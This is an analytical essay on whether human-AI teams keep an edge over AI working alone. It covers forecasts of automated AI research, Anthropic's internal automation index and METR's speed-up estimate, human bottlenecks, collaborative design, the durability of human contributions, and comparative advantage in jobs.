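Cotra expects supremacy to follow parity quickly because AI would be doing the work of millions of researchers, which would speed up the development of better AI. That speedup is uncertain because, as Greenblatt points out, much AI research needs expensive experiments or good judgment about which ones to run. Millions of fast researchers could still have to wait for computing power. He thinks that at the current rate of improvement, AI is at least several years from using such resources as efficiently as the best human experts.

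These forecasts also change quickly. In early 2026, Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. He also said that in the week before he published these views, they had shifted somewhat towards later dates.

### Anthropic's automation index

AI companies have started to measure how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

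凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its own research. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The report found that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, which is one level below full autonomy and means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or above, but none was fully autonomous.

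These figures are self-reported, and Claude both gathered the evidence and judged it. The index also can't show whether teams outperform Claude alone, because a person supervises even the 26% and nobody measured how much worse the results would be without that person.

If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work kept growing this fast, it would lead over 90% of the work by February 2027. Two measurements are too few to support that forecast, and the remaining work is probably harder to hand over. But a share far below 90% in February would show that the growth had slowed.

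### Has AI sped up AI research?

In September, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a later study by METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to staff, unpublished model results and data on computing power.

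The two findings are compatible. If AI accounted for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than a doubling.

METR is separate from Anthropic, but its estimate relies on Anthropic's data and Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. That index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Before the report was published, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that readers would have to trust its judgment more than usual.

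Staff surveys are weaker evidence. In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for relying on a small staff survey, partly because people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

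The most important finding for teams is that Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants and progress doesn't yet depend on fully autonomous work. Cotra thinks AI research would stop within weeks if agents had to continue alone. If she is right, AI research as a whole still shows synergy, even if Claude does some tasks better without help. No company has tested this by removing its researchers. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that evidence on the subject depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

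### People as the bottleneck

A team can also lose its advantage because the person is slow. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 study of its own workforce that its interactive agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. An agent that never waited could do about five times as much in the same session. Waiting is worthwhile only if the person's input makes the work about five times as valuable, or if the delay matters little because many other agents are working in parallel.

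Setting up, directing and supervising AI also rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, explains why such delays matter more as AI gets faster. If a share s of a project must still go at human speed and AI does the rest k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k).

If people do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest, making the AI's part ten times as fast makes the whole project 5.3 times as fast. Making it a hundred times as fast speeds up the project only 9.2 times, and no improvement in AI can make the project more than 10 times as fast. Companies will therefore be under growing pressure to remove human steps, including some that improve the result.

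The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. The company described three possible futures. AI progress could level off, people could keep setting the direction while a firm of 100 does the work of 10,000 or more, or AI could develop its successors by itself. Anthropic sees itself on the second path, where teams would keep their advantage but with far fewer people in each.

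### Designing AI to work with people

Some researchers think a team's advantage could last longer if developers aimed for it. Most benchmarks test AI working alone, so developers have less reason to improve how it works with people. *UpBench* (2025) describes a proposal by Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve test problems together.

*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. Haupt and Brynjolfsson mainly want human labour to remain relevant in the economy, while Kulveit and colleagues also want AI that asks useful questions, admits uncertainty and helps its users learn. They cite research which found that making an AI more accurate can make a team perform worse, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

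A proposed first experiment would use real software problems and randomly assign how each is tackled: by a person alone, an AI alone, a person and AI working at the same time, or a person and AI taking turns. Researchers would count the problems solved, check the quality of the code, and test whether people could solve more problems unaided afterwards. Including people alone and AI alone would let researchers measure directly whether teams outperform both. *CentaurEval* (2025) already compares people, AI and teams on programming problems. But its problems were designed to bring out the value of collaboration, so good team results there wouldn't show how often teams outperform both on ordinary work.

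Cleotilde Gonzalez and colleagues give more general advice in a framework published in PNAS Nexus. It treats reasoning, memory and attention as processes that people and AI can share, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*. An AI might search thousands of records and flag an unusual one, while a person works out what it means. The framework's principles include setting goals and limits, dividing roles, deciding what people should attend to and question, building shared stores of knowledge, and continuing to train and evaluate the team.

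The framework may help a team perform better now, but it doesn't estimate how long synergy can last. Some of its advice could shorten that time. If staff write down what they know so that the AI can use it, the AI will depend on them less.

Better design extends a team's advantage only if it helps the team more than it helps the AI alone. A model that learns to recognise when it is unsure can ask a person for help, but it can also use that skill to check its own work. Researchers must also compare the team with the best AI available, not just with the team's own model. Suppose a model built for collaboration scores 80 alone and 88 with a person, while a rival scores 90 alone. The team beats both of its members, but a user who wants the best result should choose the rival.

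Even then, designing for collaboration may be worthwhile because it can help people learn or keep control. Those are good reasons to fund it, but they are separate from improving performance.

### Which human advantages last longest?

The table ranks five things a person can contribute by how likely each is to remain useful as models improve. The order is a judgment based on the evidence so far and could differ by field.

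| Human contribution | What would end the advantage | Likely durability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability over long chains of reasoning | AI that finds and repairs its own mistakes | Lowest, especially where tests are automatic |
| Errors that differ from the AI's | A more accurate AI, or other models with different errors | Low |
| Private information | Giving the AI access to it | Varies widely |
| Physical access | Cheap, durable, general-purpose robots | Probably high |
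| Authority over the goal | People giving up the decision | Highest, but it may not improve performance |

Reliability over long chains ranks as the team's shortest-lived advantage because AI time horizons have been growing so quickly. The advantage from humans and AI making independent errors lasts somewhat longer, since even a very accurate AI makes some mistakes that a person could catch. But if the AI is 99% accurate, even a perfect reviewer would raise accuracy by only one percentage point, and another model might catch the same mistakes for less money.

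It is harder to tell how long a team will benefit from human judgment about what to do next. Greenblatt thinks AI's judgment is improving much more slowly than its ability to carry out tasks. But in Anthropic's own tests, the best model's choice of the next research step beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. People may still have the better idea in up to 36% of cases, but a team gains from this only if someone can recognise those cases. *Don't treat AI's skillset as static* warns against assuming that AI will improve only at what it already does well.

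#### Information that nobody wrote down

A hospital can give an AI its patients' clinical histories, but some knowledge is difficult to record. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers know things about particular machines that no textbook contains. Ajeya Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on this work, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn much of it by experiment.

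Both arguments are plausible, and they suggest that information will stay private longest when it is unprofitable to collect or keeps changing. For example, a patient's wishes may change after the AI has read the medical record.

#### Hands and robots

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that within ten years, AI could maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure without people. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he gives less than a 10% chance that it will happen within 20. Cotra thinks robots mainly lack the intelligence to use their bodies well, which better AI could fix. Lee thinks their hands, cost and durability are also serious obstacles. He cites one company's simple delivery robots, which had seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but still hadn't.

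Recent evidence supports parts of both views. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At that rate, it would fail on about 40 parts in every thousand. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that production of humanoid robots is growing quickly from a very small base, and that most buyers want them for research or marketing because they can't yet do much useful work.

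Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many physical jobs and hire people for the rest. Such a team would outperform the robot alone, though the person might contribute very little skill. Cotra and Lee also discuss people who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them, so the work would depend on them but they would have no say in it.

#### Deciding what counts as success

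Someone has to decide what a task is for, and being more capable doesn't give an AI the right to do so. Cotra limits her strongest claim about supremacy to outcomes in the physical world that an outside observer could verify, such as launching something into space. Choosing a holiday for a particular family is different, because the family's opinion determines whether the choice was good.

Human authority improves the result only if the AI would otherwise pursue the wrong goal. If a family states its wishes for a trip clearly at the start, the AI may plan the whole trip better without further discussion. The family would still have the final say, but its continued involvement would no longer improve the plan.

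### Jobs without synergy

People may keep their jobs even if AI does every task better. The economic reason is *comparative advantage*, which means being able to do a task while giving up less other work than others would.

Suppose an AI can complete 20 analyses or 10 inspections in an hour, while a person can complete 1 analysis or 2 inspections. The AI is faster at both. But it could do two analyses in the time it takes to do one inspection, while the person could do only half an analysis in the time they need for an inspection. If the person spends an hour doing two of the AI's inspections, the AI saves 12 minutes, enough for four more analyses.

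The person raises total output only because the AI's time is limited; adding them to any single inspection wouldn't improve it. In Cotra's terms, the sector has not reached supremacy as long as the person adds more than they cost.

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a good wage. The person's hour saves 12 minutes of AI time, so an employer who pays $50 per AI hour should pay the person at most $10 an hour. If AI falls to $5 an hour, the limit falls to $1. People may also keep jobs for other reasons, such as customers' preference for a human. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* argues that some human work would survive even if AI outperformed people at all mental and physical labour.

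Employment figures are poor evidence about synergy. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires while total technical hires grew. Only two of the 58 business customers Anthropic interviewed reported job losses from automation, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026). About two-thirds had hired less because of AI, and ten had hired more. These companies may have kept people because teams work better, because change is slow, or because they needed people for other work.

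### What would show who is right?

The most useful test would be to give the same tasks to people, AI and human–AI teams each time a much better model appears. Tracking the teams' lead over people or AI, whichever does better alone, would help distinguish between the main positions on how long that lead can last.

| Position | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Most fields have a temporary cyborg period | The team's lead grows, then shrinks to nothing as models improve | The lead never appears, or stays steady over many generations of models |
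| AI research will reach supremacy in the early 2030s | Agents run long research programmes alone, and human help makes less and less difference | Agents keep stalling without people, even as their test scores rise |
| Better design can preserve synergy | Teams using AI built for collaboration beat the best AI working alone, and still do after the next release | Their lead disappears when researchers use the strongest rival as the baseline |
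| Physical work will need people for decades | Robots stay expensive, fragile or dependent on human helpers | Cheap, reliable robots take over whole jobs, including repairs |

Some of these observations will be hard to make. Cotra notes that nobody would hand research over to AI when it was barely adequate, so AI could reach that milestone without anyone noticing. A company could still run a smaller test by giving agents alone a month on a real project, with the same computing budget as a team of researchers and agents.

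Indirect measures are easier to collect. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the share of AI companies' research spending that goes to capital, such as computers. A rising share would suggest that research depends less on human labour, but only a comparison with AI working alone can show whether the remaining people improve the results.
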